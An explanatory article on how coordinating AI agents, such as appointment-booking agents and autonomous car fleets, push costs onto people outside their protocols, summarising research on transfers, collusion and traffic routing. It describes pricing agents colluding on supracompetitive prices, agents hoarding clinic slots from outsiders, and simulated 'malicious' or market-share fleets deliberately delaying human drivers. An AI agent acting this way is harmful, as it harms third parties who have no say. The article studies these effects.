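# Costs that coordinating AI agents push onto people outside their protocols

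## What does it mean for coordinating agents to shift costs onto outsiders?

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out tasks for a person or company with little supervision, such as booking a flight, setting prices in an online shop or choosing a car's route. Agents increasingly deal with one another as well as with people, and they can often settle conflicts of interest among themselves, as when two cars agree which crosses a junction first or a shopper's agent and a seller's agent agree on a price. The result may satisfy everyone taking part but leave someone else worse off, such as the driver of an older car who now waits longer at the same junction. Transport engineers, economists and computer scientists have each studied parts of this problem, often using the same words for different things.

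### The terms

A protocol is a shared set of rules and messages that agents use to make requests, offers and commitments to one another. For example, a car might request two seconds of crossing time from a junction's computer and receive a yes or a no. The protocol sets the form of those messages and the rule for answering them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares such protocols to HTTPS, the standard that browsers and websites use to exchange data securely. One company may use a protocol to manage its own agents, or agents from many companies may use a common one across the internet. A communication protocol is useful only if both parties can use it, as the paper points out, so nearly every protocol has people outside it.

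An outsider is a person who is affected by what agents agree on through a protocol but takes no part in the agreement, directly or through an agent. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic and another car that is willing to make room if the first commits to moving along. A human driver who has to brake behind the second car would be an outsider to that agreement.

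Agents coordinate when they choose their actions in light of one another's, through messages, central control or learned responses, so that the joint result differs from what each would choose alone. Two pricing programs that never exchange messages still coordinate if each keeps its price high because it has learned that the other will respond to a price cut by cutting its own price. Coordination can help outsiders, hurt them or leave them unaffected.

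An externality is a cost or benefit that a decision brings to someone who had no part in making it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reorders supplies for a firm. The order changes a rival vendor's revenue and, if the item matters for safety, the risk to workers, though neither the rival nor the workers had any say in handing the purchasing to an agent. Externalities can also be beneficial. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model in which shopping agents follow their users' wishes imperfectly, which pushes market prices down. Consumers can be better off even after subtracting the cost of the agents' mistakes.

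A baseline is the situation we compare an outsider's position with to decide whether coordination made the outsider worse off. Suppose a bus trip takes twenty minutes after a city's traffic signals start responding to cars. The passenger is worse off than last year, when the trip took eighteen minutes, but better off than without the change, because growing traffic would have lengthened the trip to twenty-five.

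Two further terms come from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. If two roads into town both take thirty minutes, no single driver saves time by switching, and traffic engineers call that state a user equilibrium. In a strong equilibrium, a stricter concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, no group can change its choices together so that every member gains. Suppose one patient has a nine o'clock appointment and would prefer four o'clock, while another has four o'clock and would prefer nine. The clinic is full, so neither can do better alone. The bookings are therefore a Nash equilibrium, but not a strong one, because both patients would gain by swapping.

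Those two patients would ordinarily never find each other. Agents that share a protocol can find each other in seconds, and much of the protocol's value to its users is that it lets them leave a Nash equilibrium as a group. But the condition for a strong equilibrium considers only whether the group's own members gain. The appointment swap hurts nobody else, but some other joint moves harm people outside the group.

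### A clinic with ten slots

Suppose a clinic has ten appointment slots for twenty people, all equally in need. If the clinic assigns the slots at random, each person has a one-half chance of getting one, and any group of ten people can expect five slots on average.

In this example, twenty people want ten appointments at a clinic, and each has a 50% chance of getting one. Ten of them then get AI agents, which swap slots among themselves and see cancellations before anyone else does. When a user can't make an appointment, the agent passes the slot to another agent's user instead of returning it to the pool open to everyone. The ten people with agents end up with eight slots, leaving two for the other ten. The chance of an appointment rises to 80% for a person with an agent and falls to 20% for a person without one. The clinic sees as many patients as before, so this is a transfer of three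 slots from people without agents to people with them.

Swapping can also do some good. Suppose two further slots used to go to waste each time because patients cancelled too late for the clinic to find replacements, and the agents now fill them. Twelve people now see a doctor instead of ten, eight with agents and four without. The outsiders have still lost, since five of them used to get appointments.

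Suppose instead that the agents at the same clinic keep spare slots for future swaps, and two of those slots go unused. Eight people see a doctor, six with agents and two without. The agents' users have gained one slot and the outsiders have lost three, for a net loss of two.

| Invented case | Slots used | Users of agents | Outsiders | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 10 | 5 | 5 | |
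| Agents take slots from the pool (transfer) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Agents also fill two wasted slots (net gain) | 12 | 8 | 4 | +2 |
| Agents hoard spares and two lapse (net loss) | 8 | 6 | 2 | −2 |

A manager who tracked only the number of patients seen would see no problem with the transfer and would welcome the net gain, even though outsiders lose in both cases. Net losses can also arise beyond the made-up clinics. *Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles may not be strong* (2025) proves that connected cars, which exchange data with one another, can change routes as a group and arrive sooner while other drivers travel longer and the road system performs worse overall.

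Counting slots works as a measure here only because everyone has equal need. If the people without agents were older and sicker, the three slots would do less good for those who gained them than for those who lost them, and the transfer would cause a net loss of health.

The choice of baseline also matters, most of all when the total rises. Four slots for the outsiders is one fewer than they had before any agents arrived, two more than they get from agents that swap without filling the wasted slots, and two fewer than the six they could expect from a lottery over all twelve. The first comparison is the right one for judging whether the agents' arrival did harm, while the lottery is the right baseline for judging whether the outsiders get an equal share of what the clinic can now offer.

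Definitions of collusion run into the same difficulty. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, say that the word generally refers to secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) drops secrecy and intention from the definition, on the ground that the harm occurs with or without them. Under its definition, a group colludes if someone outside it ends up strictly worse off, and otherwise its members are only coordinating or cooperating. By that standard, the agents that fill two wasted slots are colluding when compared with the clinic before they arrived, even though two more people see a doctor, but not when compared with agents that swap slots and fill none. A test by results is easier to apply to software than a test of intent, but it requires choosing a baseline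 for "worse off".

### What outsiders pay

The plainest of these costs is delay, as at the junction where a human driver waits for cars that have reserved the crossing. Another main cost is higher prices. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory and market studies in which independent pricing agents arrived at supracompetitive prices, which are higher than sellers would charge if they competed only once. The outsiders here are the buyers, who take no part in setting the prices. Part of their loss is a transfer, because a buyer who pays two euros more gives the seller two euros. But some buyers decide not to buy at the higher price, and their loss benefits no one.

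In the clinic example, the cost to outsiders is lost access. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) mentions that people might use agents to compete for jobs, places in education and tickets for popular events, which would help the user and possibly disadvantage rivals. When supply is fixed, improving one person's odds necessarily worsens someone else's. Delay can also lead to lost access, as when an outsider hears of a cancellation an hour late and the slot is already gone.

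The last form is the extra work of proving that one is human. A website flooded with automated requests may start asking every visitor to solve a puzzle or show identification. There are good reasons for such checks. Chan and colleagues describe Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many false identities to undermine a system such as an online vote, and they want ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company that can answer for them. But honest visitors who never used an agent also have to complete the checks by hand.

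How long these costs last depends on how fast outsiders can adjust. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) notes that a policy change that might take an organisation months can take days with AI, while people need weeks, months or years to learn new skills and revise routines. If a clinic rewrote its booking rules, agents could adapt before most patients had heard of the change. Whether a loss entitles an outsider to complain is a moral question that cannot be settled by measuring the loss, since a person outbid at an honest auction also loses something.

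### Three causes that look alike

Ten people without agents get two slots where they used to get five. It is tempting to blame the coordination, but part of the loss may have nothing to do with it. Suppose, still in the invented clinic, that ten agents with no contact at all, each refreshing the booking page for its own user, would have taken seven slots and left three. Then the outsiders' loss of three slots splits into two parts:

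5 − 2 = (5 − 3) + (3 − 2)

The outsiders lost two slots because individual agents are quicker than people, and a third because the agents worked together. A rule against messages between agents would give back only that third slot. A study that compares a world with agents to a world without them cannot separate the effect of coordination from the effect of speed. To do that, researchers need a middle case in which the agents are present but do not coordinate.

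In that middle case, called separate optimisation, each agent does the best it can for its own user without regard to the others' choices. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Other diners can then find the restaurants full even if no other agent is involved. The effects accumulate when many agents behave this way, and *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* attributes the resulting externalities to each system optimising against an environment that the others are changing at the same time.

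More coordination may be the cure when harm comes from agents acting separately. Drivers who each pick their own fastest route generally produce more total travel time than the best possible plan would, and the ratio between the two is called the price of anarchy. Shared resources pose a similar problem. Hammond and colleagues report on GovSim, a 2024 test in which language models had to manage a fishing lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the best models of that year kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. The damage occurred because the models failed to agree on restraint, which is nearly the opposite of agents striking a successful bargain at other people's expense.

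Agents can also impose costs through volume alone. A hundred thousand polite requests can slow the clinic's booking page for everybody, even if the agents aren't competing for slots or responding to one another. Hammond and colleagues observe that many social arrangements work only because there are physical limits on the number of people and how much each can do. A clinic can leave its phone line open to all because few people will call it four hundred times in a morning. A single agent can produce high volume too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* contrasts a clerk who misreads a page and places one bad order with an agent that misreads the same page and keeps ordering until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. In its example, that happens forty orders later.

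These causes can be hard to tell apart. Ten agents built on the same underlying model may all request the eight o'clock slot at the same instant. Their shared model can lead them to the same choice without any agent taking account of another, even though the result looks planned from the outside. One way to test for coordination is to change what one agent does and see whether the others respond. If they carry on as before, their choices matched because of their shared design, and by the definition given above there was no coordination.

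### Where the concern comes from

Cooperative AI is a research field that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Its founders raised the worry about outsiders almost at once. In September 2020, a statement for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, listed exclusion, collusion and coercion among the possible downsides of cooperative skills. Dafoe and colleagues expanded on this in December, writing that greater skill at cooperation "may harm others who are excluded from the cooperating set". Their examples were mostly human ones, such as criminals who build reputation systems on hidden websites, bidders who rig an auction, and groups that work together to take value from society without producing any. Economists call that last activity rent seeking. In the clinic example, it happens when the agents take eight slots and the doctor sees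 no extra patients.

Despite this worry, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesized that large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative skill tend to be good on the whole. They reasoned that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate and harms the excluded only as a second-order effect, and that the direct gains will plausibly often be larger. They also pointed to history, in which larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

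A "second-order" harm is an indirect one, but it may be as big as the direct gain, as it is in any pure transfer. The argument depends mostly on the words "broadly distributed". If all twenty people in the clinic have agents, and the agents fill the two wasted slots, any ten people can expect six slots, one more than at the start. But if the agents only compete for the original ten slots, any ten people are back to expecting five, and now everybody has an agent to pay for. So the hypothesis looks strongest where coordination creates something new and everyone can join in. The historical argument is weaker here, because the eventual success of large states is little evidence of how people outside them fared in the meantime. Dafoe and colleagues left open the question of when the harms of exclusion outweigh the benefits.

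Hammond and colleagues took up the subject again in 2025, in a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation that sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They present their attention to undesirable cooperation as a departure from earlier research agendas. This slightly overstates the difference, since the 2020 paper has a subsection on exclusion and collusion, but the later report covers mechanisms in more depth and adds a real market, German petrol stations, as a case.

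Exclusion, however, no longer has its own heading, and some harms to outsiders now fit the scheme poorly. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as an outcome that could be improved for someone without making anyone worse off. When agents take eight of the clinic's ten slots, no such improvement exists, because every slot is in use and helping one patient means turning away another. The transfer therefore does not count as conflict. It counts as collusion only if the cooperation was unwanted, and a clinic might well want its patients to swap appointments. The nearest fit is a short passage in their report on "agentic inequality", the gap between people with stronger, weaker or no agents.

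*Agentic Inequality* (2025) develops that idea by distinguishing whether people have agents, how good those agents are and how many each person can run. A person with no agent is the obvious outsider, but someone who pays for a good agent that cannot use the clinic's protocol is also an outsider.

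## Do coordinated fleets slow down human drivers?

A company that runs thousands of driverless cars can decide each morning how many of them cross a river by the bridge and how many by the tunnel. It knows how long each crossing took yesterday and can estimate how many people will drive themselves across by each route today. Those people take no part in the company's routing, but it can make their journeys longer even if the company's cars drive just as people do and the number of vehicles stays the same.

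Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation and theory. In simulations, self-interested cars slowed human drivers by 0.7% in Csömör, Hungary, and by 1.7% in Ingolstadt, Germany. Large fleets under central control can instead shorten everyone's journey.

### How people choose a route

To work out what a fleet does to human drivers, researchers need a model of how people choose between routes. The most popular is the logit model, in which the quicker route attracts most drivers but not all of them, because people have different tastes and judge travel times imperfectly. If a driver can take route A or route B, and expects them to take times T_A and T_B, the share of drivers who choose A is

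P_A = exp(−T_A/s) / [exp(−T_A/s) + exp(−T_B/s)]

Here s is the spread of drivers' tastes. If s is 5 minutes and A is 3.5 minutes quicker, about two-thirds of drivers take A. If s is close to zero, nearly everyone takes A, and if s is very large, drivers split almost evenly.

Drivers also revise their expectations after every trip:

new expected time = (1 − α) × old expected time + α × time just experienced

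With a typical α of 0.2, a driver who expected 15 minutes and needed 20 will expect 16 the next day. The estimate for the other route doesn't change, because the driver has learned nothing about it. Someone who once met a bad jam on A may keep avoiding A long after the jam has cleared.

### What a fleet can do with better information

Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs*, simulated 1,000 commuters who follow these rules and choose between two routes every day. (A CAV is a connected and autonomous vehicle. A version of the study appeared in the journal Scientific Reports in 2025.) Route A takes 5 minutes when empty but has room for only 500 cars an hour, while route B takes 15 minutes and has room for 800. The time on each route rises with the square of the traffic on it:

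time = empty-road time × [1 + (cars / capacity)²]

After 200 days, when the drivers' habits had settled, the researchers replaced some of the drivers with a centrally run fleet. Each day the fleet's operator predicted exactly how many people would take each of the two routes and divided its own cars between them. The fleet's cars had no other advantage, such as being able to follow one another more closely than people do.

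A rough calculation with these roads and the logit formula shows how the fleet gains. It uses the study's default spread of 5 minutes and leaves out the simulated drivers' occasional random experiments.

| Who is on the road | Cars on route A | Average time, automated cars | Average time, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human drivers | 670 | | 15.2 min |
| Fleet of 100, 900 human drivers | 683 | 14.3 min | 15.4 min |
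| Fleet of 750, 250 human drivers | 625 | 15.1 min | 14.2 min |
| 750 informed cars choosing separately, 250 human drivers | 755 | 16.4 min | 16.4 min |

Before the fleet arrives, route A takes 14.0 minutes and route B takes 17.5, but a third of the drivers still use B. A fleet of 100 cars sends all of them down A, which saves them almost a minute each on average. A becomes more crowded and a few human drivers switch to B, so human drivers lose about twelve seconds each.

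The operator of a large fleet stops adding cars to A well before the two routes take equally long, because each added car slows the fleet's other cars there. With 750 cars, it sends about 440 by A and 310 by B. That leaves A less crowded than it was at the start, and the human drivers, most of whom use A, save a minute.

The simulation produced the same pattern. When the fleet tried to minimise its own travel time and made up a small share of the traffic, it gained at the expense of human drivers. Above a share of about 25%, both groups travelled faster than before, and human drivers gained more than the fleet. However, travel times became more unequal, because some cars now had to take a route that was much slower than the other.

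These results depend on how busy the roads are. In light traffic, human drivers lost time, and they lost more as the fleet grew. Near gridlock, it hardly mattered whether a car belonged to the fleet. Human drivers also fared better when their preferences varied less, because they were already using most of the room on the quicker route, leaving less for a fleet to take.

Jamróz and colleagues also tried four other goals for the fleet:

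- A social fleet minimises the average time of all vehicles. When small, it sent all its cars by the slower route and so paid for everyone else's improvement. With a very large share, both groups gained.
- An altruistic fleet minimises only the human drivers' time. This helped them, but the cost to the fleet rose steeply with its size.
- A malicious fleet maximises the human drivers' time. A small one had much the same effect as a selfish fleet. A large one made traffic swing back and forth between the routes and slowed everybody, its own cars included.
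- A disruptive fleet also tries to delay human drivers but puts some weight on its own travel time. Its results resembled the malicious fleet's.

The swings happen because an operator can change its plan overnight, while people need many trips to revise their expectations.

The simulation probably overstates how much a fleet can gain at human drivers' expense, because no real operator could predict human choices perfectly and real drivers often have a navigation app that shows current travel times on both routes. However, Jamróz and colleagues argue that a real city gives a fleet more opportunities because it has far more than two routes.

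### How much of the loss comes from coordination?

The fleet of 100 in the table would slow human drivers just as much if it had no operator. If 100 separate owners each knew the day's travel times, each would pick A because it is quicker, and the operator makes the same choice for them. The human drivers' twelve-second delay therefore comes from other people having better information, and coordination adds nothing to it.

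With 750 cars, coordination helps a great deal. If each of those cars took whichever route was quicker for it, they would fill A until both routes took 16.4 minutes, and everyone would be more than a minute slower than before the automated cars arrived. Under central control, everyone is faster than before. A ban on central routing would make no difference to people who share the road with a small selfish fleet, and it would slow down those who share it with a large one.

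This holds for an operator that wants short journeys for its own cars. An operator that wants to delay other people benefits more from central control, because independently controlled cars wouldn't help create a jam that didn't benefit them.

### Cars that learn separately

Many simulations have no operator. Each car learns its own route by reinforcement learning, trying different routes and gradually favouring those that earn a higher reward. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers on the street map of Csömör, a small town, with three routes for each trip. The drivers settled into habits over 1,000 simulated days. Then 377 of them were replaced by learning cars, which trained for 3,000 days while the remaining drivers' habits were held fixed. Both groups learned during a final 2,000 days.

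Each car sees which routes earlier cars on the same trip have taken, and learns from its own journeys. The cars don't exchange messages or follow a common plan. The researchers compared six rewards, giving all the cars the same one in each experiment. The table shows the change in average travel time from before the cars arrived to the end of the simulation.

| What each car tries to do | Automated cars | Human drivers | All vehicles |
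|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten its own trip (selfish) | 4.57% faster | 0.70% slower | 0.96% faster |
| Shorten its own trip and other automated cars' trips | 4.28% faster | 0.71% slower | 0.86% faster |
| Shorten its own trip and lengthen human drivers' trips | 4.59% faster | 0.75% slower | 0.93% faster |
| Shorten its own trip and everyone's average | 4.21% faster | 0.66% slower | 0.87% faster |
| Shorten everyone's average only | 23.06% slower | 0.27% faster | 7.06% slower |
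| Lengthen human drivers' trips only | 36.29% slower | 5.43% slower | 15.12% slower |

As long as a car's own travel time counted in its reward, the rest of the reward made little difference. The cars crowded onto the best routes and some human drivers moved to worse ones. Human drivers on a few trips lost noticeably more time than average, while others lost none or saved time.

More surprisingly, the cars that tried to shorten everyone's trip made the whole town slower. This is probably because one car's choice barely affects an average over hundreds of vehicles. When the average improves, the cause could be that car's choice or something other cars did, so the car has little to learn from.

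Cars that learn separately can struggle to find the best route even when the choice is simple. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 drivers with two routes, one of which was best for everybody. A single learning car found it quickly. When ten cars learned at once, each faced traffic that kept changing because the other nine were learning too. After 8,000 simulated days, only two of the learning methods had found the best route, and both had needed far more than 1,000 days. If cars did this learning on public roads, their mistakes would delay human drivers.

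### Making each car count the delay it causes

A better reward would tell each car what its own presence does to other people. Transport economists call this the marginal cost of a vehicle, meaning the total extra travel time that it causes to everyone else. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, built it into the cars' reward:

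r = −e − βm

Here e is the car's own travel time, m is its marginal cost (the total delay it causes other people), and β is the weight on m. If β is zero, the car is selfish. Suppose β is 0.1 and a car can take either a 600-second route that delays other people by 200 seconds in total or a 610-second route that delays them by 50. The weighted total is 600 + 20 = 620 for the first route and 610 + 5 = 615 for the second, so the car learns to take the second route, although it is ten seconds slower.

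To measure m, the researchers simulate the same day twice, once with every vehicle and once with one automated car removed and everyone else's route and departure time unchanged. The difference in the other vehicles' total travel time is that car's marginal cost. This works much like a congestion charge, except that it applies only to the automated cars and reduces their reward instead of taking money.

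Psarou and colleagues tested the reward on the street networks of Ingolstadt, with 1,035 vehicles, and Provins in France, with 523. Human drivers chose among four routes for 300 days and settled into habits. The researchers then replaced some of them with automated cars, which trained for 10,000 days and drove for another 100 days without learning. In both towns, and at every share of automated cars tested, selfish cars made human drivers slower than before. The next table shows the results for Ingolstadt when 40% of vehicles were automated. The figures for β = 0.2 are approximate.

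| Reward | Human drivers | Automated cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (β = 0) | 1.66% slower | 3.74% faster | 0.50% faster |
| β = 0.1 | 1.06% slower | 3.79% faster | 0.88% faster |
| β = 0.2 | 1.0% slower | 2.5% faster | 0.4% faster |

On a twenty-minute trip, selfish cars delay a human driver by about 20 seconds, and cars with β = 0.1 by about 13, so the reward removes a little over a third of the delay. Human drivers are still worse off than before the automated cars came, even though the town's average journey is faster.

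Psarou and colleagues also report that the automated cars benefit from being considerate. The difference is 0.05 percentage points, and the cars' results varied by about 0.7 points between runs, so it could easily be chance. The improvement for human drivers was 0.6 points, about three times the variation between runs in their results, so it is much less likely to be chance.

As in Csömör, the cars learned separately, with no central operator. The human drivers also stopped learning after day 300 and chose routes with fixed probabilities for the rest of the experiment. Real drivers would eventually leave a route that had filled with automated cars, which could reduce their losses or spread them to other streets.

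### Why more consideration can backfire

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 helped human drivers by another 0.1 points but set the automated cars back by 1.3 points, and traffic in the town as a whole got slower. At 0.5, the automated cars and overall traffic did even worse. The same thing happened in Provins when β reached 1.

Some of the savings the cars expected must not have materialised. A car with β = 0.2 accepts ten extra seconds only if it expects to save other people at least fifty, so each such choice would reduce the total if those savings were real. The arithmetic therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the cars had become too generous.

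Psarou and colleagues show that the cars' routes shifted as β grew but don't establish why the result was worse. Two features of their method could explain it. First, the measurement removes one car while all the others keep their routes, but in training hundreds of cars change their behaviour together. If fifty of them leave the same busy junction for the same side street, the side street jams and all fifty estimates are wrong. Second, the measurement is noisy. Removing one car from a detailed simulation can change which vehicle reaches a junction first, and small timing differences then add up over a thousand vehicles. A larger β gives that noise more influence over what the car learns.

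The method also takes a lot of computation. With 414 automated cars and 10,000 training days, it needs more than four million extra simulation runs. When the researchers applied the reward to only the 40% of automated cars whose choices affected traffic most, and left the others selfish, they kept about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers and cut the extra runs by about 40%.

Giving the considerate reward to only the most influential 10% of cars also created a fairness problem among owners. Those cars ended up 0.18% slower than before they were automated, while the selfish cars were 4.21% faster. Few people would buy a considerate car if their neighbours could buy selfish ones.

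### When altruistic cars make everyone slower

*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) shows mathematically that fully altruistic cars can increase total travel time even if they measure everything correctly. These cars count a second of anyone's time as equal to a second of their own (β = 1). The human drivers in the model care only about their own travel time and keep switching routes until none of them can save time by switching (user equilibrium).

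Suppose an altruistic car leaves a crowded road for a slow detour. It loses three minutes, and by its own reckoning it saves other drivers four minutes in total. But human drivers notice the free space and rearrange themselves. Some now take routes that get in other people's way, and the saving shrinks to two minutes. The detour has then made the total one minute worse. Yi and Wei prove that this happens with a small share of altruistic cars when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic and the following conditions hold:

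- The route that looks best for society is one that no human driver uses, because it is slower.
- The time a car loses by taking that route is greater than the time human drivers save once they have rearranged themselves.
- The routes people already use are sufficiently distinct, for example because each has at least one stretch of road to itself.

In an example network with six roads and five possible routes, total travel time rises as the share of altruistic cars grows from zero to about 5%. When Yi and Wei changed the travel time on the direct road, adding altruistic cars reduced the total overall.

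Altruistic cars never increase total travel time if every route passes through the same points in the same order, as when all drivers cross a river by one of two bridges and then pass a hill on either side. They make no difference if all routes take equally long when empty, because they then rank the routes the same way human drivers do.

Yi and Wei prove that a controller directing all the altruistic cars reaches the same result as cars that choose separately, as long as each extra vehicle on a road adds at least as much delay as the one before it. Their controller takes the human drivers' choices as given. A controller that predicted how people would respond, like the operator in the two-route simulation, could avoid the loss altogether, because it could always send its cars along the routes taken by the human drivers they replaced.

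### Fleets that compete for customers

A fleet operator may care more about turning human drivers into customers than about saving time. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) shows that such an operator can profit from making the roads unpredictable.

The example has two identical roads. Scaled so that an empty road takes 20 minutes, each road takes 30 minutes with half the traffic and 40 with all of it. Ninety per cent of people enjoy being driven, so a minute in an automated car feels like 0.7 minutes at the wheel. The other 10% dislike it, so a minute feels like 1.3 minutes at the wheel. If the fleet divides its cars evenly between the roads, every trip takes 30 minutes. In an automated car, that would feel like 39 minutes to the 10% who dislike being driven, so they drive themselves.

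Now suppose the operator tosses a coin each morning and sends 90% of the traffic down one road and 10% down the other. The busy road takes 38 minutes and the quiet one 22. The operator always gives the reluctant customers the quiet road, which feels like 28.6 minutes to them, and the others the busy road, which feels like 26.6. Anyone who drives alone has to guess which road is quiet, and averages 30 minutes. Everybody therefore prefers the fleet, although its average trip takes more than 36 minutes instead of 30.

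Average trip time leaves out most of the burden on someone who still drives alone. Their trip takes either 22 or 38 minutes, and they can't tell which before they leave. If being late is twice as bad as being early, their best plan is to allow 38 minutes every day and arrive 16 minutes early on half of those days.

Unlike the loss caused by a small selfish fleet, this harm requires coordination. Cars that chose separately would never all pick the same road on the toss of a coin. The harm also requires that drivers outside the fleet can't see which road is busy. With a live traffic map, they could take the quiet road every day, and the scheme would fail. The example also assumes that a single operator controls nearly all the traffic, so it is best read as a warning about a monopoly with better information than the public.

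### What human drivers gain from automated cars

The studies so far assume that automated cars take up as much road as other cars and brake and accelerate in the same way. Automated cars can also improve traffic for everyone around them, for example by platooning, which means driving in a closely spaced group. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2018) cites an estimate that roads could carry up to three times as many vehicles if all of them could platoon.

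In mixed traffic, the capacity gain depends on which vehicles an automated car can follow closely. Suppose a platooning car needs a third of the usual space and 40% of vehicles are automated. If an automated car can follow any vehicle closely, the paper's formulas give about 36% more capacity. If it can follow only other automated cars closely, perhaps because the cars must exchange messages, the gain is about 12%, since only 16% of vehicles are automated cars with another one in front (0.4 × 0.4). When 10% of vehicles are automated, the gains are 7% and less than 1%, respectively. Human drivers share in any extra capacity because they use the same roads.

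Selfish routing, in which each driver takes their own fastest route, can waste the road capacity that platooning adds. Lazar and colleagues construct an extreme case in which human drivers crowd onto a road where automated cars would otherwise travel without delay. Another road would be just as fast for the human drivers, but their presence on this one slows the automated cars. *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State* (2019) proves that more platooning cars never raise total delay if everyone makes the same trip and every road gains capacity in the same proportion. When some roads gain more than others, total delay can rise as cars shift towards the wrong roads.

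The best physical evidence of a benefit to human drivers concerns stop-and-go waves, the jams that form without an accident or roadworks when drivers brake slightly too hard one after another. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes experiments at the University of Arizona with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. People drove all but one, and the researchers controlled the speed of the other. In the run that *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) recounts, a wave appeared while everyone drove normally and became steady after about 90 seconds. The controlled car then smoothed it out. When a person took over that car again, the wave came back.

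The return of the wave is good evidence that the controlled car had been suppressing it, without coordinating with anyone. But a single lane with no exits or overtaking is much simpler than a motorway, where a driver can move into the gap that a steady car leaves ahead.

In November 2022 a research consortium called CIRCLES tested the idea by putting 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues into ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, for five days. *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* describes a 14.5-kilometre test stretch and a shared planner for the cars' speeds. The cars also received estimates of the traffic ahead. The coordination was meant to help everyone on the road.

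The university announcements were optimistic, but they appeared before the consortium had analysed its data. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* said that one equipped car could influence up to 20 cars around it. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) quoted a statement that the benefits reach every vehicle on the road. According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), the project aimed to make motorway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient. In the test, one automated car steadied its own speed in the rush hour and reduced the differences in speed between vehicles. Smoother traffic saves fuel and reduces braking, but it doesn't necessarily shorten journeys.

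Automation alone doesn't guarantee smoother traffic either. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) compares human drivers with a fleet using commercial adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The automated fleet turned small disturbances into stop-and-go driving and used far more fuel at a similar average speed. The size of the effect is hard to believe, because the typical accelerations in most of the paper's scenarios are close to those of emergency braking. Still, findings from the cars near Nashville may not apply to ordinary cruise control, because those cars ran software designed to calm traffic.

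Cities with robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, are the natural place to measure how fleets affect other people's journeys. Such a measurement would have to separate the effect of the operator's routing from the effect of having more cars on the road. Planning studies often set the question aside. *Robo-taxi Fleet Coordination at Scale via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, assumes that the fleet does not change travel times in New York, Shenzhen and San Francisco, on the grounds that a small fleet has a negligible effect on congestion. That assumption is reasonable for a few hundred cars in a large city, but it prevents the model from showing whether a growing fleet would delay human drivers.

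## How do traffic signals that respond to connected cars treat everyone else?

A connected car that exchanges data with a traffic signal may get to cross a junction sooner. Someone else then waits, perhaps a cyclist, a pedestrian or a driver whose car has no connection.

The evidence comes from simulations and small mathematical models. Human drivers do well when autonomous cars only fill gaps that would otherwise go unused, but badly when the junction's rules restrict their turns or when connected cars from every direction compete for the green light. In one small example, three connected cars that change roads together save a total of 15 seconds but delay seven other connected cars by a total of about 98 seconds.

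### How a car reserves a crossing

Most research on automated junctions builds on Autonomous Intersection Management, a protocol that Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone described in 2008. A computer called the intersection manager takes bookings from approaching cars. Sharon and Stone (2017), in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections*, set out the steps:

1. The car sends a request with its size, speed, acceleration, expected arrival time and the lanes it will use to enter and leave the junction.
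2. The manager simulates the car's path across the junction.
3. If the path conflicts with no earlier reservation, the manager approves the request. Otherwise it refuses, and the car may ask again after a set time.
4. A car with a reservation must cross at the time and along the path that the manager approved. A car without one must stay out.
5. The car reports when it has left the junction.

To check for conflicts, the manager divides the junction into small tiles and works out which ones the car would occupy at each moment. Suppose a northbound car has booked the central tile until 10.6 seconds from now, and a westbound car requests the same tile from 10.4 seconds. The manager rejects the request, so the westbound car slows slightly, requests the tile from 10.7 seconds and gets it. A lost message delays the car but endangers nobody, because no car may enter without approval.

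The usual rule is first come, first served. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) notes that this rule needs very little information. But *Blue Phase* (Rey and Levin, 2018) cites an earlier study which found that it caused more delay than ordinary signals in some common cases, such as junctions between unequal roads. An intersection manager that chooses the best order can always do at least as well as a traffic light, because it could copy the light's timing.

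### Cars that cannot ask

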